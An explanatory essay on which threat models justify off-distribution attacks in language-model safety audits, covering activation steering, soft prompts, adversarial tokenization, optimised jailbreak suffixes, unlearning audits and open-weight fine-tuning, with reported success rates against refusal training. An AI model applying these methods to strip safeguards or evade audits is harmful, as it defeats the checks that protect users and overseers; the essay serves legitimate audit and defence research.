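# Which threat models justify off-distribution inputs in safety audits

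## Safety audits, threat models and the ways of altering a model

A safety audit of a language model is a structured check of whether the model, and the practices around it, meet stated standards for preventing harm. It is often done by people outside the company that built the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) treat verifying the developer's own safety claims as the main task, and want auditors to have "deep, secure access to non-public information". In the simplest audits, auditors send the model text and read its replies. Auditors with more access can feed the model vectors that match no word, change the numbers inside it while it runs, or retrain it on new examples. These methods can produce failures that text alone did not, and readers of the audit must then decide how much those failures matter.

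Take a model that refuses every harmful request an auditor types, but complies once the auditor adds a vector to its activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, tested a model very close to this description. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, which its makers had hardened by training it under attacks on its activations. The researchers gave it 572 harmful requests in plain text, and none got through. Next they forced its answers to open with an agreeable first word, a trick that succeeded on 77% to almost 100% of requests with six other models. Again none got through. Then they steered the model, shifting its activations by a fixed vector, and 91% of the requests succeeded. (They scored success by searching the replies for set phrases, which is a rough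 measure.)

The same results would support a damning report or a reassuring one, depending on whom the auditor assumes to be attacking the model. Anyone who has downloaded it can do what the researchers did, and its refusals offer almost no protection against that person. A customer who uses the same model through a chat window cannot change its activations, and on the evidence of those 572 requests, the refusals hold.

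### How text becomes output

A request passes through several stages inside the model, and an auditor can interfere at each of them.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which the Llama 3 tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin". The pieces "peng" and "uin" would spell the same word, but the tokenizer's rules produce one standard split for each string. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. The model also uses information about the token's position. After the lookup, the model works only with vectors.

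The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors at the current and earlier positions, computes a correction and adds it to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The values along the way are the activations. In the notation of Mishra and colleagues, the activation at position $i$ in any chosen layer is

$$r_i = F(r_{<i}, s_i; \Theta)$$

where $s_i$ is the token at that position, $r_{<i}$ stands for the activations at earlier positions, and $\Theta$ for the weights, the parameters that training has set and that stay the same from one request to the next. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next.

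Steering adds one term:

$$\tilde{r}_i = F(\tilde{r}_{<i}, \tilde{s}_i; \Theta) + \lambda v$$

The vector $v$ is the same at every position, and the number $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the steering. Tildes mark steered values. Each steered activation feeds into later ones, so the effect carries through the whole answer.

To obtain $v$, researchers usually run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations over each set, and take the difference. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), this procedure yielded one direction per chat model. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests they had nearly always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates this finding by deriving a separate direction for each of several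 sets of requests and studying how far they overlap. The complication hardly matters to an attacker, since one vector was still enough to break the hardened Llama model.

### What each intervention requires

Finding an intervention and applying it often take different access. The table follows the access needed to apply it, from least to most intrusive.

| Intervention | Where it enters | Usually needed to find it | Needed to apply it |
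|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Tokenizer | A chat window | A chat window |
| Optimised string of real tokens | Tokenizer | Gradients from this model or a similar one | A chat window |
| Image or audio | The encoder that turns it into vectors | Gradients, or many queries | A product that accepts such files |
| Soft prompt | Embeddings | Gradients from this model | A way to submit vectors in place of text |
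| Activation edit | Between layers | Activations on contrasting requests | Control of the computation as it runs |
| Weight edit | Parameters | Training examples and some computing power | Write access to the weights, or a fine-tuning service |

Gradients measure how a small change in each input would change the output, which makes searching for a harmful input much faster than guessing. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) used gradients from open models to find a suffix that made an affirmative reply likely when attached to almost any request. The search required access to the models' internals, but the resulting suffix consisted of real tokens.

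Images and audio fall between text and raw vectors because many products accept them from anyone, like text, but their values vary almost continuously, like those of vectors. An attacker can therefore adjust them by tiny amounts. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes that attackers can apply gradient methods directly to images, whereas the discreteness of text is one of the main obstacles to attacking language models.

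A soft prompt avoids that obstacle by skipping the tokenizer. In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues kept the model's weights frozen, placed a few adjustable vectors after the embeddings of an instruction, and tuned them all at once until the model's predicted answer approached a chosen reply. They put no limit on how far the vectors could move. The resulting vectors generally do not correspond to any tokens, as *MixAT* (2025), a study of training against such attacks, also notes.

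Activation edits and weight edits overlap. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) shows that an engineer can write the removal of a refusal vector directly into the weights, which gives the same behaviour with no extra computation at run time. These methods are collectively called tampering. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for tampering tests, defines the term as modification of a model's weights or latent representations, meaning its internal vectors. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also counts perturbed embeddings as tampering, so the term covers soft prompts too.

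More intrusive access is not always harder to obtain. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and NIST counts public fine-tuning interfaces, like openly available weights, as a form of control over the model. A customer of such a service can change the weights, within the provider's limits, but may have no way to submit a soft prompt.

### What a threat model contains

The threat model determines which of these interventions an auditor should worry about. It states who might cause harm, what they want, what they know, what they can see and change, and what resources they have. The idea comes from computer security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against malicious inputs, asks for the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023)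 separates what an attacker knows from what an attacker can alter, since someone may know a model's parameters without being able to change the copy that a company runs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) includes computational effort in its account of capability.

A filled-in threat model can be short. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes a cybercrime group that wants to maximise profit, can run or query the best language models, is technically skilled, though less so than a state, and is short of money and staff time. The researchers therefore infer that the group will prefer cheap attacks on many victims to expensive attacks on a few. An auditor who accepted that description would be much more concerned about a jailbreak that anyone can copy and paste than about an attack that takes a specialist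 a month for each victim.

Without such limits a safety claim has no definite meaning. Carlini and colleagues point out that an unconstrained attacker could simply flip bits in the network's weights, and no defence against malicious inputs was ever meant to stop that. One of the measures they discuss for classifiers makes the point precisely. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label and $L$ the size of the model's error. Robustness is then the average, over many inputs, of

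$$\max_{x' : D(x, x') < \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)$$

that is, the worst error the attacker can cause with any altered input $x'$ that stays within distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The threat model fixes the set over which the maximum runs. Enlarging the set can only make the worst case worse or leave it unchanged. The hardened Llama model's 0% and 91% are estimates over two different sets of permitted changes, so they do not conflict. They also cannot go into one average. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, carries the same warning: success rates from different threat models are not comparable.

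Carlini and colleagues conclude from this that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model may be useful research but "is not a break of the defense", because nobody claimed protection against it. The same rule applies to audits, with a caveat about who chooses the threat model. Researchers who publish a defence choose their own and accept the consequences, whereas a company under audit has a commercial interest in a narrow one. The steering result still counts against a developer that intends to publish its weights, even if it promises safety only against typed text. An auditor therefore has to check first whether the threat model matches how people will get access to the system, and then whether the failure falls within it.

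### Whose access the audit is about

Any audit involves three kinds of access: the access the auditor has, the access an attacker has under the threat model, and the access an ordinary user has through the product. Arguments about tampering often go wrong by confusing them.

An auditor may have more or less access to a model than an attacker. An auditor may have the weights of a model that no outsider can access, but a thief who copies those weights has more access than an auditor who received only a login. An attacker can also have less access than an ordinary user. NIST describes attackers who never query the model and instead plant instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read for someone else.

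Whether a harmful input counts against a hosted model, one that stays on its provider's servers, depends on the access needed to deliver the input rather than the access needed to find it. Suppose an auditor with full access to the model uses gradients to find such an input. If the input is a string of real tokens, it counts against the hosted product because anyone can type it, even though no customer could have found it the same way. A soft prompt found with the same access and mathematics does not count, because customers cannot submit it. Schwinn and colleagues observe that services such as ChatGPT are mostly available through interfaces that accept only natural language. An attacker also cannot transfer a soft prompt from another model because, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) explains, different models have different embedding spaces.

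The access needed to discover an attack still affects the resources an attacker needs, though less than one might expect. Attackers who lack gradients for their target can compute them on an open model and try the resulting string on the target. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) reports that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading hosted models of 2023, were found this way. Those models are old now, but the method does not depend on anything specific to them.

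The label "black-box" can also mislead. Mishra and colleagues correctly class the forced first word as an attack that needs no view of the model's internals, but it does need an interface that lets the caller begin the model's answer, which a plain chat window does not offer. An auditor who describes the attack only as "black-box" omits this requirement, which a reader would need to know.

### Rare inputs and unsendable inputs

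Researchers call an input off-distribution when ordinary use would not produce it. Some of these inputs are merely rare. For example, a string of gibberish that switches off refusal may never occur by accident, but anyone who has it can enter it into the product. Other off-distribution inputs cannot be sent through the product at all.

Rarity is a poor reason to dismiss a failure. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, so the system will almost certainly look perfect. But a service that handles a billion requests will fail about once on average, and an attacker who learns the trigger can cause the failure at will.

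An input that an attacker cannot send is harder to interpret, a problem that predates language models. NIST describes it in malware detection, where a detector reads numerical features of a program. Researchers could fool the detector by adjusting those features directly, but the adjusted values often broke constraints that real data must satisfy, in which case no attacker could use them. Soft prompts have the same limitation when a service accepts only text. Steered activations do too, because Mishra and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that almost surely no prompt can produce them.

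Which inputs an attacker can supply depends on the interface. Geh and colleagues kept the wording of harmful requests the same but searched for unusual ways to split them into tokens. On one standard set of requests, Llama 3's average score on a scale from 0 (refusal or useless reply) to 1 (full and relevant help) rose from 0.023 with the standard split to 0.275 with the searched one. The resulting behaviour is prompt-reachable, meaning that some sequence of real tokens produces it. But a person who types the request gets the standard split, and only someone who can submit tokens directly or run the model themselves can choose another.

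Internal states that no request can produce also vary in how far they are from normal ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested steering on small reasoning tasks, such as naming the day four days after Monday. Ordinary steering moved activations in a straight line, and the model's outputs strayed far from their usual pattern. When the researchers moved activations along the curved region that normal requests occupy, the outputs passed smoothly from one answer to the next. If an auditor reports only that steering broke a model, readers can't tell whether the activations had left that region.

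Finally, an unsendable input can bring out behaviour that a sendable one also brings out. With Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters), Mishra and colleagues measured success rates of 40% for plain harmful requests, 98% with the forced first word and 100% with steering. Steering therefore added almost nothing to the forced first word, a much simpler attack. On the hardened model, steering succeeded 91% of the time, and none of the text attacks they tried had a comparable success rate. However, a few hundred requests cannot show whether some other prompt would succeed.

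### The case against query-only audits

The 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues framed the current debate. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors had done little more than query the leading systems. The paper takes its main categories from software testing and adds two of its own.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, try attacks built on other models, search without gradients |
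| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | All of the above, plus searches that the extra information guides |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, through an interface that prevents copying | All of the above, plus gradient attacks, activation edits, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | The same, plus copying the parameters |
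| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results | Examine how the developer built and tested the model, and aim other tests better |

They argue that auditors who can only query a model can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. These auditors have to guess which requests to send, and such searches have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and hidden triggers. A finite set of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there are none. Query-only auditors also cannot examine the system's components separately, so when a request is refused, they cannot tell whether the model declined it or a separate filter caught it. And a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

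Deeper access helps with each of these problems, and Casper and colleagues argue that it helps even when the public will only query the system. Gradients speed up the search for bad inputs. Fine-tuning on a few examples can restore harmful abilities that earlier safety training had only suppressed. Attacks on activations may reach failures that are hard to trigger through inputs, because concepts that matter to the model's reasoning are represented more abstractly in activations. Their evidence that resistance to such attacks correlates with resistance to malicious inputs came from image models, and in 2024 the case for language models was largely an extrapolation.

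The strongest of developers' own objections is that an auditor given a model's weights could leak them. Casper and colleagues respond by proposing interfaces that run an auditor's tests without releasing the parameters, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and legal duties like those that bind financial auditors. They also report that Google, when lobbying over the draft EU AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. They call that claim unsubstantiated.

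Mishra and colleagues accept auditors' use of white-box tools, but they object to treating a white-box success as proof that a prompt could do the same, and they want evaluators to report white-box and prompt results separately. This is compatible with the 2024 paper, which is mainly about how to find problems and much less about how to score one that appears only under tampering. Carlini and colleagues note that robustness against an attacker with full access implies robustness against one with less access, but not the reverse. A model that withstood every possible tampering attack would therefore also be safe from prompts, though real audits try only some of these attacks. A model that fails under tampering may still be safe from prompts, so auditors need a further reason to count the failure against it.

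Three reasons could justify such a test. First, an attacker may be able to do the same thing, as anyone can with a model whose weights are public. Second, the test may put a bound on failures that nobody can search for directly. Che and colleagues compare this to engineers designing buildings for loads well beyond their intended use. Third, the test may remove something that distorts the audit, such as the model's recognition that it is being tested.

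## Whether a forced output shows a real capability

All three reasons assume that the failure reveals something about the model, and with soft prompts it may not. An attacker tunes the prompt's vectors until the model produces a chosen text, and this can succeed even when the model has no knowledge of the subject. The content of such a forced output comes from the attack, whereas elicitation brings out something the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction for further training, which may only make behaviour the model could already produce more likely, or may make new behaviour possible.

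The distinction between a forced output and a real capability matters whoever the attacker is. Suppose an auditor tunes a soft prompt until a model outputs a recipe for a poison, using that recipe as the target text. Anyone repeating the attack would already need the recipe, so they would learn nothing from the output.

### The first results

In 2024 Schwinn and colleagues used soft prompts to remove refusals. They trained the prompts to make a model begin its reply with an agreeable opening line specific to each harmful request. With a separate soft prompt for each request, all four open models they tested complied at least once with nearly every request. They also tuned a single soft prompt on 130 requests and tested it with Llama 2 on the other 390 in the set. It succeeded on 93.6% of them, compared with 88.8% for a version of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to stop refusing.

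They then tried to recover facts from models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. One was a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. On 55 questions about the books, the original Llama 2 answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned version 3.6%. With soft prompts, the unlearned version reached 30.9%, so most of the knowledge seemed to be still there. The researchers recommended soft prompts as an "interrogation" tool for unlearned models.

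The scoring favors the attack, however. The original model had one try at each question, whereas the attacked model got credit if any of its many replies contained the right keyword. When the researchers sampled 100 replies per question without the soft prompt, the unlearned model scored 27.8%. The soft prompt therefore added about two correct answers out of 55. Combining the soft prompt with sampling gave 38.2%, more than the original model's score, which suggests that the scores do not measure the same thing. The researchers also did not compare the results with those of a model that had never been trained on the books.

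### The same attack on models that never knew

Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made that kind of comparison. They worked with Llama 2 (seven billion parameters) and Llama 3 (eight billion). Their main benchmark was TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. A model that came out before TOFU cannot know these people. (Strictly, that guarantee covers only Llama 2, since Llama 3 is the newer of the two.)

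The researchers attacked each model in its original state, after training on the TOFU answers, and after unlearning by each of seven methods. These methods ranged from raising the model's error on the unwanted answers to training it to say that it does not know. The attack appended a few soft tokens, their name for the single vectors of a soft prompt, and tuned them for up to 3,000 steps to make the model give the benchmark's answer. If that failed, the researchers doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. They measured difficulty by the number of soft tokens needed. If the attack could detect successful unlearning, unlearned models should have needed more soft tokens than models that still knew the answers.

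| State of the model | Llama 2: average soft tokens needed | Llama 3: average soft tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the invented authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on them | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

No pair of models differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.509. Difficulty varied so much between questions (the standard deviations are about as large as the averages) that the comparison could have missed a small difference. But the first row alone shows that a forced output need not reflect anything the model learned, because about three vectors were enough to make a model recite facts about nonexistent people it had never read about. When the researchers allowed 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

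The results on the Harry Potter benchmark were harder to interpret. The unlearned Llama 2 needed between 4.1 and 6.5 soft tokens on average, depending on how the researchers formatted the prompt, and an ordinary Llama 3 needed 5.6. They had no figure for the original Llama 2 because they had used it to write some of the test items. In a chat format, the unlearned model also revealed supposedly forgotten knowledge when they paraphrased the questions by hand. These plain-text answers showed that the unlearning had failed, which the soft-token counts could not show.

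For their last experiment, Chen and colleagues drew characters at random from 94 printable symbols to make strings that no training set would contain. A single soft token forced the model to produce 150 such characters, and ten forced more than 400. Some searches got stuck and had to start again, but never more than ten times for one string. The researchers conclude that the attack is too powerful to audit unlearning, and they warn against using it to declare unlearning methods ineffective.

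### How much a single vector can hold

Some arithmetic makes the random strings less surprising. Each character is one of 94 equally likely symbols, so 150 of them contain

$$150 \times \log_2 94 \approx 983 \text{ bits.}$$

A soft token for either model is a list of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, these numbers can hold $4096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ bits, and the string takes up 1.5% of that.

The model cannot read out everything the vector's numbers could store, so the true limit is lower. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* by tuning one vector at a time to make a frozen model reproduce a given text. With Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters), one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens from a novel, or 792 tokens of random words, at 99% accuracy or better. The vector supplied about 4,900 bits for the novels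 and 4,500 for the random words, which is around 7% of the theoretical capacity but more than four times what the 150-character strings required.

They also compared old novels, which the models had probably seen in training, with fan fiction published after October 2024, which they could not have seen. The limits were nearly the same. Kuratov and colleagues found that success depends on how uncertain the model is about the text beforehand. For a question $x$ and a target answer $y$, that uncertainty is

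$$-\log_2 p(y \mid x),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the answer without any attack. If the number is below the vector's capacity, the attack can supply what is missing.

This explains why the results in the table barely vary. Knowing a fact lowers the number of bits the attack must supply. But according to Chen and colleagues, every text in TOFU is shorter than 150 characters, so even an answer made of random symbols would fit into one vector. Known and unknown answers are both far below the limit, so an auditor can learn almost nothing from the attack's success or failure about whether the model knew the answer.

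### Why some input exists for almost any output

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that common transformer designs are almost always surjective, meaning that for every possible output, some input produces it. The result holds for all but a negligible set of parameter values, so long as the attacker may choose the input vectors freely.

The core of the proof is short. In most current transformers, each part of a layer normalises its input, which brings the vector to a limited length, before it computes the correction that it adds to the running total:

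$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is the normalisation and $f$ can be any continuous function. Because the normalised vector has limited length, the correction can never exceed some size $M$. To obtain a desired output $y$, the attacker needs an $x$ that satisfies

$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The right-hand side lies within distance $M$ of $y$, so it maps any large enough ball around zero into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind sends at least one point to itself, and that point is the input the attacker wants. The same argument applies to each part in turn, and so to the whole stack. It doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so safety training can't change the conclusion.

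The demonstration used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The targets were 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, years after GPT-2 was trained, and 25 strings of random words. For each target, a search chose input vectors one at a time so that the model's output at each position matched the corresponding token of the target. All 45 searches succeeded, at about ten seconds per token.

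The theorem covers less than the paper's subtitle ("Can you elicit any behavior from your model?") might suggest. It proves that an input exists, not that anyone can find it efficiently. It applies to input vectors rather than prompts made of real tokens, so it does not contradict the proof by Mishra and colleagues that almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered activation. It also does not cover text that a model writes step by step, because in both the theorem and the demonstration the attacker controls an input vector for every output position, whereas a chatbot feeds its own output back in. Jiang and Haghtalab show that surjectivity fails in a simple version of that process, because each output vector must lie within a fixed distance of the one before. The evidence that a few soft tokens can force long generated text comes from the experiments of Chen and Kuratov, and the theorem does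 not strengthen it much.

The attacker must also know the target output in advance. Jiang and Haghtalab compare the attack to asking a model to repeat after you, because it cannot extract private data or weapons knowledge that the attacker does not already have. They point out that a forced output can still do harm when the model controls a robot. Someone who already knows the exact path that would make a drone hit a building only needs the drone to fly it.

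There is one important exception for language models. The output has two parts, $y = ab$, where $a$ is a stock opening such as "Sure, the answer is" and $b$ is the rest. The attacker knows $a$ and tunes the attack only to produce $a$. Once the model begins to comply, it tends to continue, and $b$ may contain information the attacker did not have.

Schwinn and colleagues used targets that began a response without giving away the answer. For Harry Potter, these were affirmative openings written by GPT-4 and checked by hand. For TOFU, they used the same four-word phrase every time. Chen and colleagues put the whole answer into the target, so their result does not overturn the earlier one. It shows that forcing a model to produce a full target answer is no evidence that the model knows it, but leaves open how much evidence an attack that supplies only the opening provides. The model could still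 invent the rest, and Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether their attack made the models hallucinate more. An auditor therefore needs a way to distinguish knowledge from invention.

### Attacking a model known to lack the knowledge

The most direct control is to repeat the attack on a model that certainly lacks the knowledge. If the attack still succeeds, it is supplying the content or letting guesses count as successes.

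Chen's full-target attack fails this test, but an audit by Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, passes it. They invented 400 people, gave each a birth year, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number, and trained two models to memorise them. Then they applied five unlearning methods to some of the entries. Their auditor saw the questions and the answers with the private value blanked out. It fed the model each question followed by the blanked answer and changed how the software picked the next tokens. For a postcode, it allowed only letters and digits in the proper places and chose the *least* likely one each time, because unlearning that raises the model's error on the right answer may leave that answer at the bottom of the ranking, where it can still be recovered.

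After one of the unlearning methods, the model gave nonsense when asked for a postcode in the ordinary way, but the inverted rule recovered nearly 97% of the postcode information. The researchers also trained a control model on the same data without the entries to be forgotten. On that model, the inverted rule made no difference for postcodes and insurance numbers, and the small differences for the other two attributes went in both directions and were about what chance would produce. The attack had therefore recovered information that unlearning left behind. However, the postcode test was tiny, covering five people with four phrasings of the question for each.

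Outside such experiments, a control model is hard to find. Retraining a modern language model without the unwanted data is computationally infeasible, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). Auditors can plant invented facts in a model, have the developer unlearn them, and use the original model as the control. This tests the unlearning method, but not whether the model has lost its knowledge of, say, dangerous biology. That knowledge is scattered through the training data, and no otherwise identical model lacks it. A smaller or older model might lack it, but would be a poor substitute. A single vector could make the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reproduce 1,568 tokens, but a one-billion-parameter relative only 512. An attack might therefore fail on the smaller model because of its size, leading the auditor to conclude wrongly that the larger model has the knowledge.

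When an attack stops a model from refusing, comparing its answers with those of a control model that lacks dangerous knowledge helps show whether the attack released any. The control can still stop refusing, and may then write fluent, confident and useless instructions. A score based on the absence of phrases like "I can't assist" would count this as a success. If expert graders find the audited model's answers no more accurate than the control's, the attack has broken the refusal without releasing dangerous knowledge. That is still a failure of the refusal training, but it is much less alarming than a release of dangerous knowledge, and the audit report should list the two findings separately.

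### One attack for many questions

Auditors who have no control model can tune a single attack on some questions and score it only on others. A soft prompt cannot contain answers that were not used to tune it.

Refusal failures do well on this test. Schwinn and colleagues tuned a soft prompt on 130 requests, which gave it no content for the other 390, so whatever the model wrote in response to those came from the model itself. This is good evidence that refusal was a shallow restriction on a general tendency to answer, whether or not the answers were accurate. Their knowledge result also held up, as a soft prompt tuned on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions reached 28.6% on the rest, only slightly below the 30.9% on the questions used in tuning.

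Unseen questions are not always independent of the seen ones, however. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5 on a few hundred of them. Phi-1.5 is a small Microsoft model older than the benchmark, so it had no knowledge of TOFU's invented authors to recover. Its accuracy still rose substantially on questions about invented authors it had not been trained on. Since learning about one invented author should not help with questions about another, the model must have learned regularities in how the questions and wrong answers were written. The same could happen with a soft prompt.

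The two controls work better together. Let $A$ be a model's score on unseen questions under attack and $B$ its score on the same questions without it. A reasonable measure of recovered knowledge is

$$(A_{\text{audited}} - B_{\text{audited}}) - (A_{\text{control}} - B_{\text{control}}),$$

which removes whatever the attack achieves through test-taking tricks alone. The Harry Potter figures lack the second bracket. They suggest that knowledge survived unlearning, and the hand-paraphrased questions point the same way, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

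The score also depends on the form of the answer. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests of hazardous biology knowledge, an optimised string of real tokens brought the score to 53.9% when they took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A to D it assigned the highest probability, but only 26.3% when they checked the answers it wrote out. An attacker seeking dangerous knowledge has no list of four options to choose from, so the written answers are the ones to count.

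### Comparing what goes in with what comes out

A third control compares how much information an attack contains with how much it extracts. If the attack contains less, the difference must have come from the model.

Feng and colleagues apply this to an earlier attack that used a 100-token string to get an unlearned model to score about 55% on a biology test of some 1,300 questions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can hold around $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits. Each question has four options, or two bits, so 55% of the answers come to about 1,430 bits. The string had room for these answers, so they conclude that the test cannot distinguish knowledge the attack recovered from knowledge it supplied. They want evaluators to give attackers a fixed "injection budget" and to report it.

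The calculation is too strict for that attack, because a string with room for an answer key does not necessarily contain one. Whoever tuned the string used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. The string could not have picked up the remaining answers, except through the kind of regularities found in TOFU. The capacity test does not work at all for soft prompts, because every soft prompt would fail it. The full key to 1,300 such questions is 2,600 bits, at two bits each, and a single vector for Llama 3.1 can deliver well over 4,000.

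It makes more sense to count the information that the auditor supplied through the target texts and the scoring. In Chen's experiment, the auditor supplied the entire answer, so the model's contribution is unknown. Schwinn and colleagues supplied no answers in their targets, but their scoring did add information. Picking the one correct reply out of 100 supplies up to $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits per question, and an attacker who does not know the answer could not pick it. The postcode audit has the best balance between information recovered and information supplied. Three letters and three digits come to about 24 bits, or 120 bits for the five people. The auditor supplied the wording around the missing value, the format of a postcode and the decision to look at the bottom of the ranking instead of the top.

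Refusal failures usually do show a real capability. An opening such as "Sure, here is a guide", followed by the attacker's own words, adds nothing to the request, so any correct step that follows comes from the model. The exception is a target text that includes some of the instructions themselves. An auditor can't detect this from a success rate alone, so the report needs to give the target texts or at least say where they stop.

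With weight edits, it is harder to tell whether the model already had the capability, because fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge but can also teach it again. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much predictive information a model absorbs from its training data. The estimate is the number of bits needed to encode the data while the model is still learning from them, minus the number needed once it has finished. If the model's ability improved greatly while it absorbed little information, that would suggest fine-tuning had elicited an existing capability.

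### Auditing deletion without an attack

A developer can also offer evidence of unlearning that involves no attack. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, start from someone who has asked for their data to be deleted and wants to know that it happened. The provider has the model from before and after, and can compare the probability that each gives to an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens:

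$$G(x, y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[ \log p_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

If $G$ is large for the deleted data and close to zero for everything else, the provider can point to a change that affected this person's data in particular. Tiwary and colleagues found that none of the eleven unlearning methods they checked had this property while also forgetting thoroughly, preserving ability on other data, and leaving no trace from which an outsider could learn what had been deleted.

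A large gap shows that an answer has become improbable, but it doesn't show that the answer is gone. Hu and colleagues were able to identify the postcodes they recovered because those postcodes had become extremely improbable. One of the methods they defeated, gradient difference, counts as both auditable and thorough at forgetting in the newer study, although that study used different data and models.

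Tiwary and colleagues propose a remedy that widens the gap with further training where necessary. When a user asks a question, the original model drafts the answer, and the system rejects any draft to which the unlearned model assigns too low a probability. In their tests, users got answers much like those of a model that never saw the data. But the original model is still on the server with everything it learned, and a person who obtained the whole system could run that model without the check.

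## Open-weight release

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone who downloads them the same access as someone who has obtained a provider's whole system. Anyone can alter a released model, some people will, and nobody can take the release back. An auditor assessing what harm a release could do must therefore test altered versions as well as the published one.

### How well the premises hold

Almost anyone with some technical skill can remove an open-weight model's refusals. *TamperBench* tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 open models of up to eight billion parameters, five of them with extra defences. It scored each model's help with harmful requests from 0 to 1, and counted only altered models that kept at least nine-tenths of their score on a general knowledge test. For every model, at least one alteration raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Greater size did not protect a 70-billion-parameter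 Llama 3, which scored 0.93 in a smaller trial after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

Adding a dangerous skill to a model is harder than removing its refusals. The attacker needs suitable examples, computing power and some knowledge of training, and far fewer people have all three. But one skilled person can publish a modified model for everyone else to use. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

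Those versions also show that some people will alter a model if they can, but not that anyone has fine-tuned one to build a weapon. For harms that severe, an auditor has to assume a capable attacker even without evidence of one.

The claim that release is permanent is the strongest of the three. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". A developer who learns of a new attack can fix the next model but not the copies already on other people's machines. Attack methods will also improve, so the capability an auditor finds on release day is likely to understate what attackers can get from the model later.

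The argument also depends on alteration making the model more dangerous. Disabling a model's refusals does not make it more dangerous if it has no dangerous knowledge, so the audit has to find out whether the model has such knowledge or could easily acquire it.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before releasing it in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

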